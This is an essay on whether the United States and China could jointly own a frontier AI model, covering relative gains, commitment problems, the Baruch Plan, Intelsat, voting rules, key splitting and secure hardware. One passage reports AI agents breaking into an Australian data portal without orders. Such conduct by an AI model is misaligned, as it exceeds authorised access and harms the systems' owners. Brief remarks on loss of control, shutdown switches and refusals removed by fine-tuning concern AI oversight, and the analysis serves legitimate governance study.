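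Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls", according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Recently, though, Washington has made most of the moves and Beijing has held back. Both governments seem able to pause the escalation when their economies have enough to lose. That is somewhat encouraging for joint ownership, but in trade each side can punish the other painfully and visibly, and neither has a comparable way to respond to a secret cyber unit.

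### The dispute over whether China is racing

A spiral needs two participants, and some scholars argue that China isn't racing to build AGI. In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that the race was between American companies, and that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was imminent. In their view, the government wanted factories and offices to adopt AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports. They saw no sign of a vast state project like the Manhattan Project.

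Kulacki, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, came to a similar conclusion from a conference in Tokyo. His evidence is thinner, because he relies mainly on one unnamed Chinese expert. The expert said that the big Chinese companies were pursuing AGI, but that Chinese companies in general cared more about robots and other products they could sell now. This fits what the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang told Global Times in November 2026. He expected the American lead in the best models to last for some time, but thought that China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap and widely available. This emphasis on practical uses may reflect a shortage of chips, since a country that can't get enough of them to lead may decide that leading is unimportant.

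Critics also say that AI companies benefit from talk of a race. Werner argued in 2024 that American AI companies had begun to present China as a mortal threat to win government support and avoid unwelcome rules. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke made the same complaint in 2025, citing OpenAI's warning that "America loses" unless the government helped with energy, copyright and state regulation. The companies clearly had an interest in this message, but they could exaggerate a race for profit and still be right that there is one. Their motives are therefore only a reason to check their claims.

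More importantly, Werner argues that such talk can create the race it describes. If Chinese leaders come to believe that whoever loses will be permanently subjugated, they have a strong reason to catch up by any available means, and American companies can then cite China's efforts as proof of the race. In April 2025, Brundage and Werner thought Beijing did not yet see AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule. They recommended that Washington keep competing but assure Beijing that it didn't intend to use AI against the party's authority at home.

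An arms spiral doesn't depend on AGI, even if all these scholars are right about it. China could have no interest in AGI and still buy AI-guided drones because the Pentagon has them. Robots that can work in a factory are also useful to an army. The Cairo Review goes too far when it claims that China's leading AI companies have little or no connection to the military, because army tenders have since named both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

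Those tenders don't prove that there is a spiral. Both armed forces are adopting AI, but they might do so even without a rival because it saves time and money. Proof would require evidence that one side changed its plans or budgets because of what the other had built, and most documents that could show this are secret. The public evidence for a spiral in chip controls, though one with long pauses, is much stronger than the evidence for one in AI weapons.

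### When an accident looks like an attack

A frightened government is also more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. AI agents make such accidents more likely, because they can do things that nobody ordered. When OpenAI's agents broke into the Australian data portal, Australia had no reason to suspect an American attack, because the two countries are allies. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese power company during a crisis over Taiwan, officials in Beijing might have had only minutes to decide whether the break-in was an attack.

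Suppose they consider an accident and an American attack equally likely, and Washington says that it was an accident. An innocent government would always say so, and a guilty one would say so perhaps 95% of the time, so the denial lowers the probability of an attack only from 50% to about 49%. Washington could reassure them more by quickly handing over the agent's full logs. If an innocent government would do this 80% of the time, and a guilty one could produce convincing forgeries 20% of the time, the probability would fall to about 19%. These numbers are again only illustrative, but they show why a channel for evidence is much more useful than a channel for messages. However, even an innocent government could hesitate to release the logs, because they might reveal an American company's secrets.

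A joint model would make it even harder to tell who was behind an attack. Investigators can sometimes recognise a model by patterns in its behaviour, but if both countries use the same one, those patterns won't show who was running it. A shared record of the model's use could settle the question within hours, but if each country ran its own copy, the victim would have to rely on records kept by the suspect.

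The danger would be greatest if one government were already considering a strike on the other's data centres to stop it from reaching AGI first, as The Cairo Review warns could happen. A data centre's owner might then mistake a stray agent in the cooling system for the start of that strike and hit back at once. A joint lab would make this less likely at its own sites, because an attack on them would damage both owners' property. It would not reduce the risk at the national data centres that train military models.

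In September the two presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such channels help only if messages reach the people who need them. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks before, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile from an American submarine. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had his nuclear briefcase open before officers determined that the rocket was heading out to sea.

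## Why a leader would share, and why a follower would doubt it

President Trump gave the simplest objection to joint ownership in September 2026, when he said that a leading country doesn't "open it up". "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said of the Chinese, according to CBS News, and he added that some people put the American lead at two years. An American president who shared the best model would give up that lead. Chinese leaders, meanwhile, would doubt that the United States would really hand over its best work if it didn't have to.

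### When a partner's gain counts as a loss

Trump's remark is about *relative gains*, meaning how much a state gains compared with its rival, as opposed to how much it gains in itself. A joint model could bring Americans better medicines and safer software and still look like a bad deal to Washington if China gained more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this into a formula in 1988:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

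Here *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the state minds a gap in the partner's favour. Suppose a joint model is worth 3 to the United States and 9 to China, which starts further behind. If *k* is 0, the United States values the deal at 3 and accepts it. If *k* is 1, it values the deal at 3 − (9 − 3), or −3, and refuses, as it would at any *k* above 0.5. Grieco expected *k* to be high between long-standing adversaries, in matters of security, and where a state can easily turn its gains into power, and all three conditions hold for the United States and China on AI.

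Unequal terms could solve the problem. If China made up the difference by paying more of the costs or supplying rare earths, so that each country gained 6, *k* would no longer matter. An equal split of costs and computing time may therefore be harder to agree on than an unequal one. But the two governments would first have to agree on how much each was gaining, and it is hard to value a model that can both design drugs and find faults in a rival's routers.

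Grieco assumed that states mind a rival's gains. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, showed that states that care only about their own wealth can behave the same way, because a rival may use its gains to win a later war. Whether they do depends on how destructive war would be. Suppose the United States and China each hold half of a prize, and sharing a model would raise China's chance of winning a war over it from 50% to 60%. If China's losses from fighting would equal 5% of the prize, war would be worth 55% of the prize to China, more than the half it already holds, so the United States should refuse to share. If those losses would equal 30%, war would be worth only 30%, and China would have no reason to attack even with the model.

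Two nuclear powers would both lose far more than they could win in an all-out war, so on Powell's reasoning the United States and China could safely share a good deal. They have more to fear from forms of conflict that do the attacker less harm. An attacker loses very little by breaking into a port's computers, and a better model would make the break-in easier.

Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter less once there are more than two. A state that turns down one partner may then fall behind all the others who cooperate. In an exchange between the three scholars, Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realists' argument. AI is in any case close to the two-state case, because the United States and China have most of the chips.

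### Promises that become costly to keep

Even if the two governments agree on terms that satisfy both, they may still face a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain that would benefit both fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. Repeated dealings don't make the promise more believable, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

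Unlike states in a security dilemma, Fearon's understand each other perfectly and their aims never change, so more summits would not help them.

He applies the idea to preventive war, in which a state attacks because its rival is about to become stronger. In an illustration of his model with invented numbers, two countries dispute something worth 1 a year. Each values a year's benefits 10% less than the previous year's, so all the benefits together are worth 10. The weaker country currently has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would bring it losses worth 1. Fighting now is therefore worth 4 to it, which is half of 10, minus the losses of 1.

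Next year, a breakthrough will permanently raise the stronger country's chance of winning a war to 80%. It will then be able to demand 90% of the prize: the 80% it could expect to win, plus 10% that the weaker country would give up to avoid the cost of fighting. The weaker country will be left with 0.1 a year, which is worth 0.9 today. Even if it received the whole prize this year, waiting would bring it only 1.9, compared with 4 from fighting now, so it attacks. A permanent equal split would have been worth 5 to each country, but nobody could have made the stronger country keep to it after the breakthrough. If war cost the weaker country 5 instead of 1, fighting would be worth nothing and it would wait.

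Each country in a joint lab would have this problem with the other. The United States might sincerely promise to put its best work into the lab, but an American team elsewhere might then find a way for AI systems to improve their own successors. Keeping that method in a secret national project could be worth far more to the United States than the whole partnership. The promise would therefore be least reliable for the discoveries China most needed the United States to share, and Chinese officials would know this before they signed.

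American officials could foresee a different betrayal, in which China learned from the joint lab and then left. China would join with fewer chips and less experience than the United States. After two or three years, its engineers would know how to train a frontier model and its data centres would hold a large stock of chips, so China would lose much less by leaving than it would have at the start. The United States could protect itself by withholding know-how from the lab, but this would give China a reason to leave sooner.

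Fearon thinks bargains are also fragile when the thing traded is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for territory near Leningrad and offered a larger, emptier area in return. Finnish leaders refused because they feared the trade would leave them less able to resist his next demand. The Soviet Union invaded that November. A frontier model resembles the land Stalin wanted, because whoever receives it becomes better able to demand more. Powell (2006) argues that Fearon's commitment problems all work through much the same mechanism, in which power can shift so far that the side that gains will no longer accept today's fair bargain.

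Delaney suggests in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that an AI that refused to help its owner subjugate other countries could make the owner's promise believable. But the refusal would have to survive fine-tuning, and current models' refusals do not.

### A bargain that keeps the leader ahead

A leader could pay a rival to stay out of a race, but the leader may stop paying once it is far enough ahead. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether sharing technology would work better. They model two states, a leader and a laggard, that start some number of discoveries apart.

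In each period, each state decides whether to do research. Research costs 1 and may produce a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states. Both states benefit from a discovery they both have, but the leader gets the whole benefit of one that only it has. Any new discovery might also be "transformative AI", which ends the race. The state that makes it gains in every later period, and the other loses. Neither state knows beforehand how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI.

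Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader makes the final breakthrough and keeps it. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, and both states suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

The threat of a race enforces the bargain. If the leader misses a delivery or the laggard resumes research, cooperation ends for good. The threat stays credible because sharing keeps the laggard from falling further behind. If the leader paid in money instead, the gap would grow with every discovery until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader had no reason to pay. The laggard would see this coming and resume research earlier, the leader would anticipate that, and the deal could collapse before it began. Stafford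 and Trager find that payments can work in some cases, but that in others only sharing does, mainly when ordinary discoveries come quickly and the final breakthrough is far off.

The size of the gap is crucial. In one example, a state doing research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and one discovery in ten is the final breakthrough, so a state working alone would take 25 periods on average to reach it. The payoff per period is 1 for winning the race and −4 for losing it.

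| Gap at the start | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Would share | Would rather race, because it could easily overtake | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Would share | Would stop its research | Bargain |
| 3 or more discoveries | Would rather race, because it will probably win anyway | Would stop its research | Race |

This "Goldilocks effect", as Stafford and Trager call it, doesn't always occur. If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, and if they bring too much, no bargain is possible at any gap. Higher stakes can make a bargain more feasible. When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the bargain becomes impossible at any gap, because the laggard would let the leader win and the leader no longer fears a race enough to share.

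A bargain is still possible under some conditions when inspection is imperfect, as two variants show. In one, the laggard can do research in secret. In the other, it can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader delivers one older discovery on a fixed schedule. But in each variant only one state lacks information about the other, while Washington and Beijing would both lack it to some extent.

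Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and received help with civilian nuclear energy. Several of these states were close enough to a bomb to demand something in return, but most were not so close that they preferred to build one. The example is disputed, and Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

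A jointly owned frontier AI would break several assumptions of Stafford and Trager's model. The most important is that the leader always stays ahead and eventually wins, since joint owners would have the same AI at the same time. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint lab so that neither country has to accept defeat. Stafford and Trager's laggard does accept defeat, in return for benefits along the way, so China would have to regard an American victory as tolerable.

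Their leader can also share older discoveries while holding back the dangerous one. Joint owners couldn't divide a frontier model this way, because the skill needed to repair routers can also be used to break into them.

Their two states are also equally good at research, and the one behind can resume at full speed whenever it likes. But China has far fewer chips than the United States, and if its labs closed for five years, their engineers would find other work and its threat to race again would fade. A joint lab would better preserve that threat because Chinese engineers would keep their skills. China's threat to leave would then be more believable, which would discourage American cheating but also increase the American fear of being abandoned.

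The model therefore supports a more modest arrangement than joint ownership, in which the United States gradually shares older or safer technology while keeping its lead. Trump might find that easier to accept, though China might not.

### Whether racing is worse, even for the leader

A leader might still share if it feared the alternative enough. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue from the racers' own premises that it should. They assume, without argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments are rational, well informed about this, and mainly concerned with survival.

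On those premises, a rival that expected to lose might attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the leader could avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing. The leader might keep its progress secret, but that is difficult with huge data centres. Or the rival might think it could still win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to be careful.

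If the leader avoided war, it would still have to control a machine more powerful than any army. A decisive lead probably requires very rapid progress, because slower progress would give rivals time to catch up, but rapid progress also leaves the least time to learn how to control the machine. If the leader did control it, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so the United States might cease to be a democracy even if it won the race.

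Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. A state needs less trust to hold back when the danger is greater. In the earlier example, a state needed to be 67% confident of its rival's restraint, but it would need to be only 22% confident if mutual restraint were worth 10 instead of 4.

One of their own examples shows how a race could start anyway. Suppose the American government thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the government considers both outcomes equally terrible, it will build. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

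Game theorists at RAND have not settled on one answer either. RAND describes a study in which the race could become a prisoner's dilemma. But *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that accumulating dangers such as misuse or loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. The outcome depends largely on how governments weigh those dangers against the reward for being first.

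Even if Katzke and Futerman are right, their argument supports not building superintelligence, rather than building it jointly. Joint ownership would mainly reduce the risk of war. Joint owners could still lose control of the superintelligence, and the people in charge would still have enormous power, though two governments might restrain each other.

That risk may be smaller than *The Manhattan Trap* suggests. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios in which the pursuit of AGI might lead to preventive war. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, the main danger is an attack by the state that is behind.

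Practical obstacles make it doubtful that a trailing state would attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to strike, because no obvious threshold separates a tolerable AI project from an intolerable one. The fear of a Chinese attack is therefore a fairly weak reason for Washington to share. Beijing might have a better reason to want a share early, since the greater danger is that a country with AGI will attack others to keep them from getting it.

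### If a lead never becomes decisive

All these arguments weaken if AI can't give anyone a decisive military advantage. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon explains why he doubts that even AGI could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, whether by a first strike or a missile shield.

A first strike has to destroy every target at once. Suppose a country has a total of 100 submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only 37%. Even at 99.9% per target, the attacker has nearly a one-in-ten chance of missing at least one and losing its cities. It also can't rehearse the attack to check the 99.9% figure. The defender could add decoys or move its missile submarines into lakes. A perfect missile shield would have similar problems, and a rival could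 smuggle bombs past it.

North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win.

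If he is right, a breakthrough hardly raises the leader's chance of forcing its will on the follower, so the follower has little reason to attack. The leader would also lose less by sharing, but the follower would need a share less, and Katzke and Futerman's warning would lose its premise.

Delaney thinks a country that built superintelligence alone would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive advantage, while a reader who had looked into the question put the likelihood below 10%. Both figures are guesses, and governments will have to guess too. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right.

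Fearon also allows for smaller advantages. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces near Taiwan in the first days of a war. A lead like that couldn't subdue a nuclear power, but it could easily be valuable enough to keep secret.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had a much clearer lead in nuclear weapons than it has in AI today. It had about nine atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had none. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the US representative to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that the world put the technology under common ownership. He called for an international authority with "managerial control or ownership of all atomic-energy activities potentially dangerous to world security" and the power to license and inspect safer activities.

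The plan drew on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group of American officials and scientists had written that March. They thought inspectors alone couldn't stop governments from diverting material from national plants to bombs, so an international body should run the dangerous plants. They also proposed spreading the plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would still have plants of their own. A joint AI lab could spread its chips among countries for the same reason.

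Baruch wanted the control system to be working, with punishments in place, before the United States stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had. He said a country would need "more than words" before it gave up such weapons. He also wanted to prevent permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the punishment of violators.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. They would work out the methods of control in committees, and the veto would remain.

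Each proposal required the other side to take the greater risk first. Gromyko's would have had the Americans destroy their bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Baruch's would have had the Soviet Union open its territory to inspectors and give up control of its plants while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviets would then have had to trust the United States, and a commission mostly friendly to it, to agree that the controls were good enough. Even after the Americans had destroyed their last bomb, only they would have known from experience how to build another.

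Both sides had grounds for suspicion. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, while the commission was still debating. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, within weeks of Baruch's speech. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

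A better sequence might not have saved the Baruch Plan, because Stalin badly wanted a bomb of his own and his scientists were only three years from testing one. In Stafford and Trager's terms, the laggard may have been too close to stop. Their bargain avoids one of the plan's faults, because the leader hands over something at each step and neither side has to give up everything first. Joint owners of an AI model couldn't easily do the same. The United States could release computing time in monthly instalments, but it couldn't take back the weights once China had a copy.

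### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

Forty years later, President Ronald Reagan made an offer much closer to sharing a frontier model when he said he would share a missile shield with the Soviet Union. He had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 to develop weapons that could shoot down nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could attack first and use the shield against whatever Soviet missiles survived.

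Reagan's letter to Mikhail Gorbachev of 25 July 1986 proposed that if either country wanted to deploy a missile defence after 1991, it would first have to offer a plan for sharing the benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If the two sides had not agreed after two years of negotiation, either could deploy its defence on six months' notice. The terms therefore required only an offer and negotiation, so an American government that preferred to keep its shield to itself could have let the talks fail.

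The two men met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October. According to the official notes, Gorbachev said he couldn't take the offer seriously. He said the United States wouldn't even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery with the Soviet Union, and that sharing missile defence would amount to "a second American revolution". Reagan answered that he would have rejected the project himself if he thought it couldn't be shared.

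Reagan may well have meant his promise to share the shield. But his term would end in January 1989, so a successor would have had to keep the promise, when the United States had a working shield and the most to lose by sharing it. Sharing might also have taught Soviet engineers how to defeat the shield. Gorbachev judged the promise by what Washington was already doing, and Chinese officials could do the same today. A government that restricts China's access to rented chips in Malaysia would have trouble convincing them that it meant to share its best model.

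The two leaders came close to agreeing on drastic cuts in nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted on confining missile-defence research to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without a deal.

In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to missile defence as a condition for an agreement on medium-range missiles, even though the United States had not made its promise to share missile defence any more convincing. That December the Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, had argued that an attacker could overcome the shield for much less than the defender would spend on it. Gorbachev also badly needed to cut military spending, so their advice was probably only part of the reason. But a country can more easily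 accept a rival's lead, and sign agreements despite it, when the lead no longer looks decisive.

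## Votes, custody of the weights and the right to leave

Gorbachev had only Reagan's promise that the United States would share its missile defense system. Joint owners of a model could ask for stronger guarantees, such as a vote on what the lab does, part of the key that unlocks the weights, and agreed terms for leaving. These guarantees would offer little protection if the stronger partner could ignore them.

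### How the votes add up

International organisations decide by simple majority, by larger majorities, by votes weighted according to money or use, or only with certain members' consent. Posner calls this variety "bewildering" in *Voting rules in international organizations*. With only two owners, most of it disappears. If the United States and China have one vote each, a majority requires both votes, so each has a veto. If the votes are weighted 51 to 49, the larger owner decides everything under simple majority, and each owner has a veto under a two-thirds rule. Two rivals must give someone else a vote to avoid both mutual vetoes and control by one side.

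Suppose the two rivals admit five neutral countries, perhaps Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Under weighted voting, each rival has 40 votes and each neutral country has 4.

| Rule | Two equal rivals | Two rivals and five neutrals |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, one vote each | Both must agree | One rival and three neutrals can win, and so can four neutrals alone |
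| Mutual veto | Both must agree | Both rivals must agree |
| Weighted votes, simple majority | Both must agree | One rival and three neutrals can win, but neutrals alone can't |
| Weighted votes, two-thirds majority | Both must agree | Both rivals must agree, and the neutrals make no difference |

A member's influence isn't closely proportional to its share of the votes. If decisions required a simple majority, and the United States and China had 49 votes each and Switzerland had 2, Switzerland would settle every dispute between them. Each rival would have a strong reason to bribe, threaten or spy on the Swiss.

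### Training, release and shutdown

The effect of a voting rule depends on what happens when a vote fails. If the owners can't agree to train a stronger model, they keep the old one, so a mutual veto lets either rival stop the lab from advancing. American delegates might vote no because the safety tests worry them or because an American company is about to overtake the lab, and the Chinese delegates couldn't tell which.

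Under simple majority voting, China could win a vote with the support of three neutrals, whether or not votes are weighted. The neutrals pay little and have no frontier model, so they would probably favour training a stronger one. But training it might need chips in Nevada, and the outvoted American government could refuse to supply them. With equal votes, four neutrals could even order a training run that both main owners opposed, which weighted voting would prevent.

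If a vote to *release* a new model fails, the model stays inside the lab. Suppose the model finds security flaws in routers far faster than its predecessor, and Washington wants 90 days to repair American networks while Beijing wants to release it at once. A mutual veto would let Washington delay the release for 90 days or for as long as it chose. Under a simple majority, the neutral countries would decide, and they may have unrepaired routers too. The owners could avoid some of these disputes by letting each country release its own version at home, but an attacker in one country can reach routers in the other. Publishing the weights would be irreversible, so it makes sense to require both rivals' consent for that, even if a majority decides ordinary releases.

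A mutual veto lets either owner block training or release, but it also lets either owner keep a dangerous model running by vetoing a shutdown. To prevent this, the owners could make permission to run the model lapse every 30 days unless both renew it, so that either could stop the model by refusing.

In a hypothetical example, each member's experts have a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of mistaking a safe one for dangerous, independently of the other members.

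| Who can shut the model down | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Both rivals together | 49% | 1% |
| Either rival alone | 91% | 19% |
| Any four of seven members | 87% | 0.3% |

The seven-member vote looks best only because the calculation assumes that members judge independently and honestly. In practice they would read the same test results and tend to miss the same dangers. The rivals would also have reasons besides safety for their votes. If American hospitals and power companies relied on the model more than Chinese ones did, China could threaten to stop it during a crisis over Taiwan. Weighted votes bring back the same problems. Under a simple majority, one rival and three neutrals could stop the model, while under a two-thirds rule either rival could again keep it running.

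### Intelsat

Intelsat, which built the first worldwide communications satellite network, shows how weighted voting worked for a strategic technology. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, tells Intelsat's history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

In the early 1960s the United States could have built the network alone. But the Kennedy administration wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise serve only the profitable routes. It negotiated with European states, Canada, Japan and Australia, and they signed interim agreements in August 1964.

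Votes followed each member's estimated use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. Comsat, an American company, managed the satellites. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%, so some Europeans had to agree. For a few of these, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

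The allies accepted American dominance of Intelsat partly because the interim agreements committed everyone to renegotiate. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. Under the definitive agreements of 1973, the American vote could not exceed 40%, and Comsat had to hand over management by 1979. Everyone had expected the American lead to shrink. The United States gave up later influence in return for control of the early choices, above all what kind of satellite to build.

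A country that leads in AI might reject this trade because the most important choices could come late, when AI systems begin to improve their own successors. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if it expects its dominance to grow.

The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat. The United States had kept the first talks out of the United Nations because it feared Soviet delays, and the Soviet Union had little need for an international network because most of its long-distance calls were domestic. In 1971 it founded a rival system with its allies, Intersputnik, in which each member had one vote. Intersputnik remained so small that the United States could safely ignore it. Intelsat shows that weaker allies will join a project dominated by one country if they can't build their own. China can build its own models, so its position is closer to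 the Soviet Union's, but the United States could hardly ignore a Chinese frontier model.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill adapts the idea to AI. The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. Other countries and companies could buy shares later. MacAskill would encourage China to join on those terms but doesn't make it a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join.

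| Shareholders | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models of their own | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Countries vote in proportion to their equity, and companies have no vote. Most matters need only a simple majority, which the United States holds alone. A few major decisions, such as releasing a model, publishing its weights or setting limits on the values it is trained to have, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that these rules are meant to give other countries real influence over those decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day.

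The founders' vote is a more important check than the two-thirds majority. Until later buyers take up their 23%, the United States holds 52 of 77 shares, or 67.5%, enough for a two-thirds majority on its own. But six of the nine founders must also agree, so any four of the other eight can block a major decision, even though four average-sized founders would together own only about 7.5% of the equity.

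Training a stronger model isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could start a training run with its own votes alone, within a safety policy that a two-thirds majority had approved. MacAskill wants these runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, with private companies doing the work under contract. Members would promise not to train models above a certain size outside the project without its approval.

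Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, in case the United States seized the project once it had built AGI. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. For the same reason, the leaders of all the founding states would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. MacAskill doesn't explain whether a single founder could use a switch alone. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the essay, he concedes that "plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this". As an alternative, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

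The arrangement would be interim, like the first Intelsat agreements, and the members would have to replace it within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill presents the design as unfinished, expects many details to be wrong, and says he has grown more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the design.

### If the second founder were a rival

The United States couldn't keep its 52% majority if China were the second founder. Allies who already rely on the United States for their defence may accept a permanent American majority, but a country that fears American domination won't. The founders' vote wouldn't protect China either. If China were a tenth founder, a two-thirds vote would take seven founders, and the United States could find the other six among its allies. China would need its own veto over the major decisions, and probably over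 training too.

Putting half the data centres in the United States and half in China could work well. Each government could seize only the half on its own territory, and neither could run the model at full scale alone.

The shutdown switches, which protect allies against an American seizure, would be far more dangerous between rivals. Beijing could turn off American hospitals' software in a crisis, and Washington could do the same to Chinese hospitals. Letting each country destroy only its own chips would be much easier to accept, but it wouldn't stop the other side from carrying on.

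The promise to renegotiate might survive, since neither government would want to be bound forever by terms it accepted in a hurry. The benefits to outsiders might also survive, since they give outsiders less reason to steal the model. Dividing the weights would be more useful between rivals than between allies, as long as neither rival could get enough of the pieces from its own allies.

### Dividing a key

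The lab can encrypt the file of a trillion weights and divide only the key, which is a very large number. MacAskill suggests splitting it with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Say the key is 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The lab picks a random curve that passes through 7 when *x* is 0, for example *y* = 7 + 2*x* + *x*². It then gives each holder one point on the curve:

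| Holder | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 10 |
| China | 2 | 15 |
| Singapore | 3 | 22 |
| Switzerland | 4 | 31 |
| Brazil | 5 | 42 |

Only one curve of this type passes through any three given points, so three holders can work out the curve and read off the 7. For the first three holders, the calculation is 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two holders learn nothing useful, because every possible key has a curve that passes through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that two holders learn nothing at all.

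If any three of five key holders could unlock the weights, the United States could do so with two neutrals and without China. The rivals could prevent this by splitting the key into three numbers that add up to it. The United States would hold one, China another, and the neutrals would divide the third number among themselves so that any two of them could recover it. Unlocking the weights would then require both rivals and two neutrals. This voting rule would be harder to ignore than one in a treaty, because a government can't decrypt the weights without all three numbers.

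Unlike voting, dividing the key also creates a risk that nobody could ever read the weights again if China destroyed its part. The division protects the stored file, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Once the holders have put the key together on an ordinary computer, whoever runs that computer can copy the weights and keep them.

### Running a model that no partner can read

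Secure hardware could deal with this by keeping the decrypted weights inside a sealed part of the chip, called a *trusted execution environment*. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of the program it is about to run and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Each holder checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program the owners approved. If they match, the holder encrypts its part of the weights' decryption key so that only that chip can read it. The chip combines the parts, decrypts the weights and starts answering questions. Users encrypt their questions too, so the host country can't read the weights or its partner's questions.

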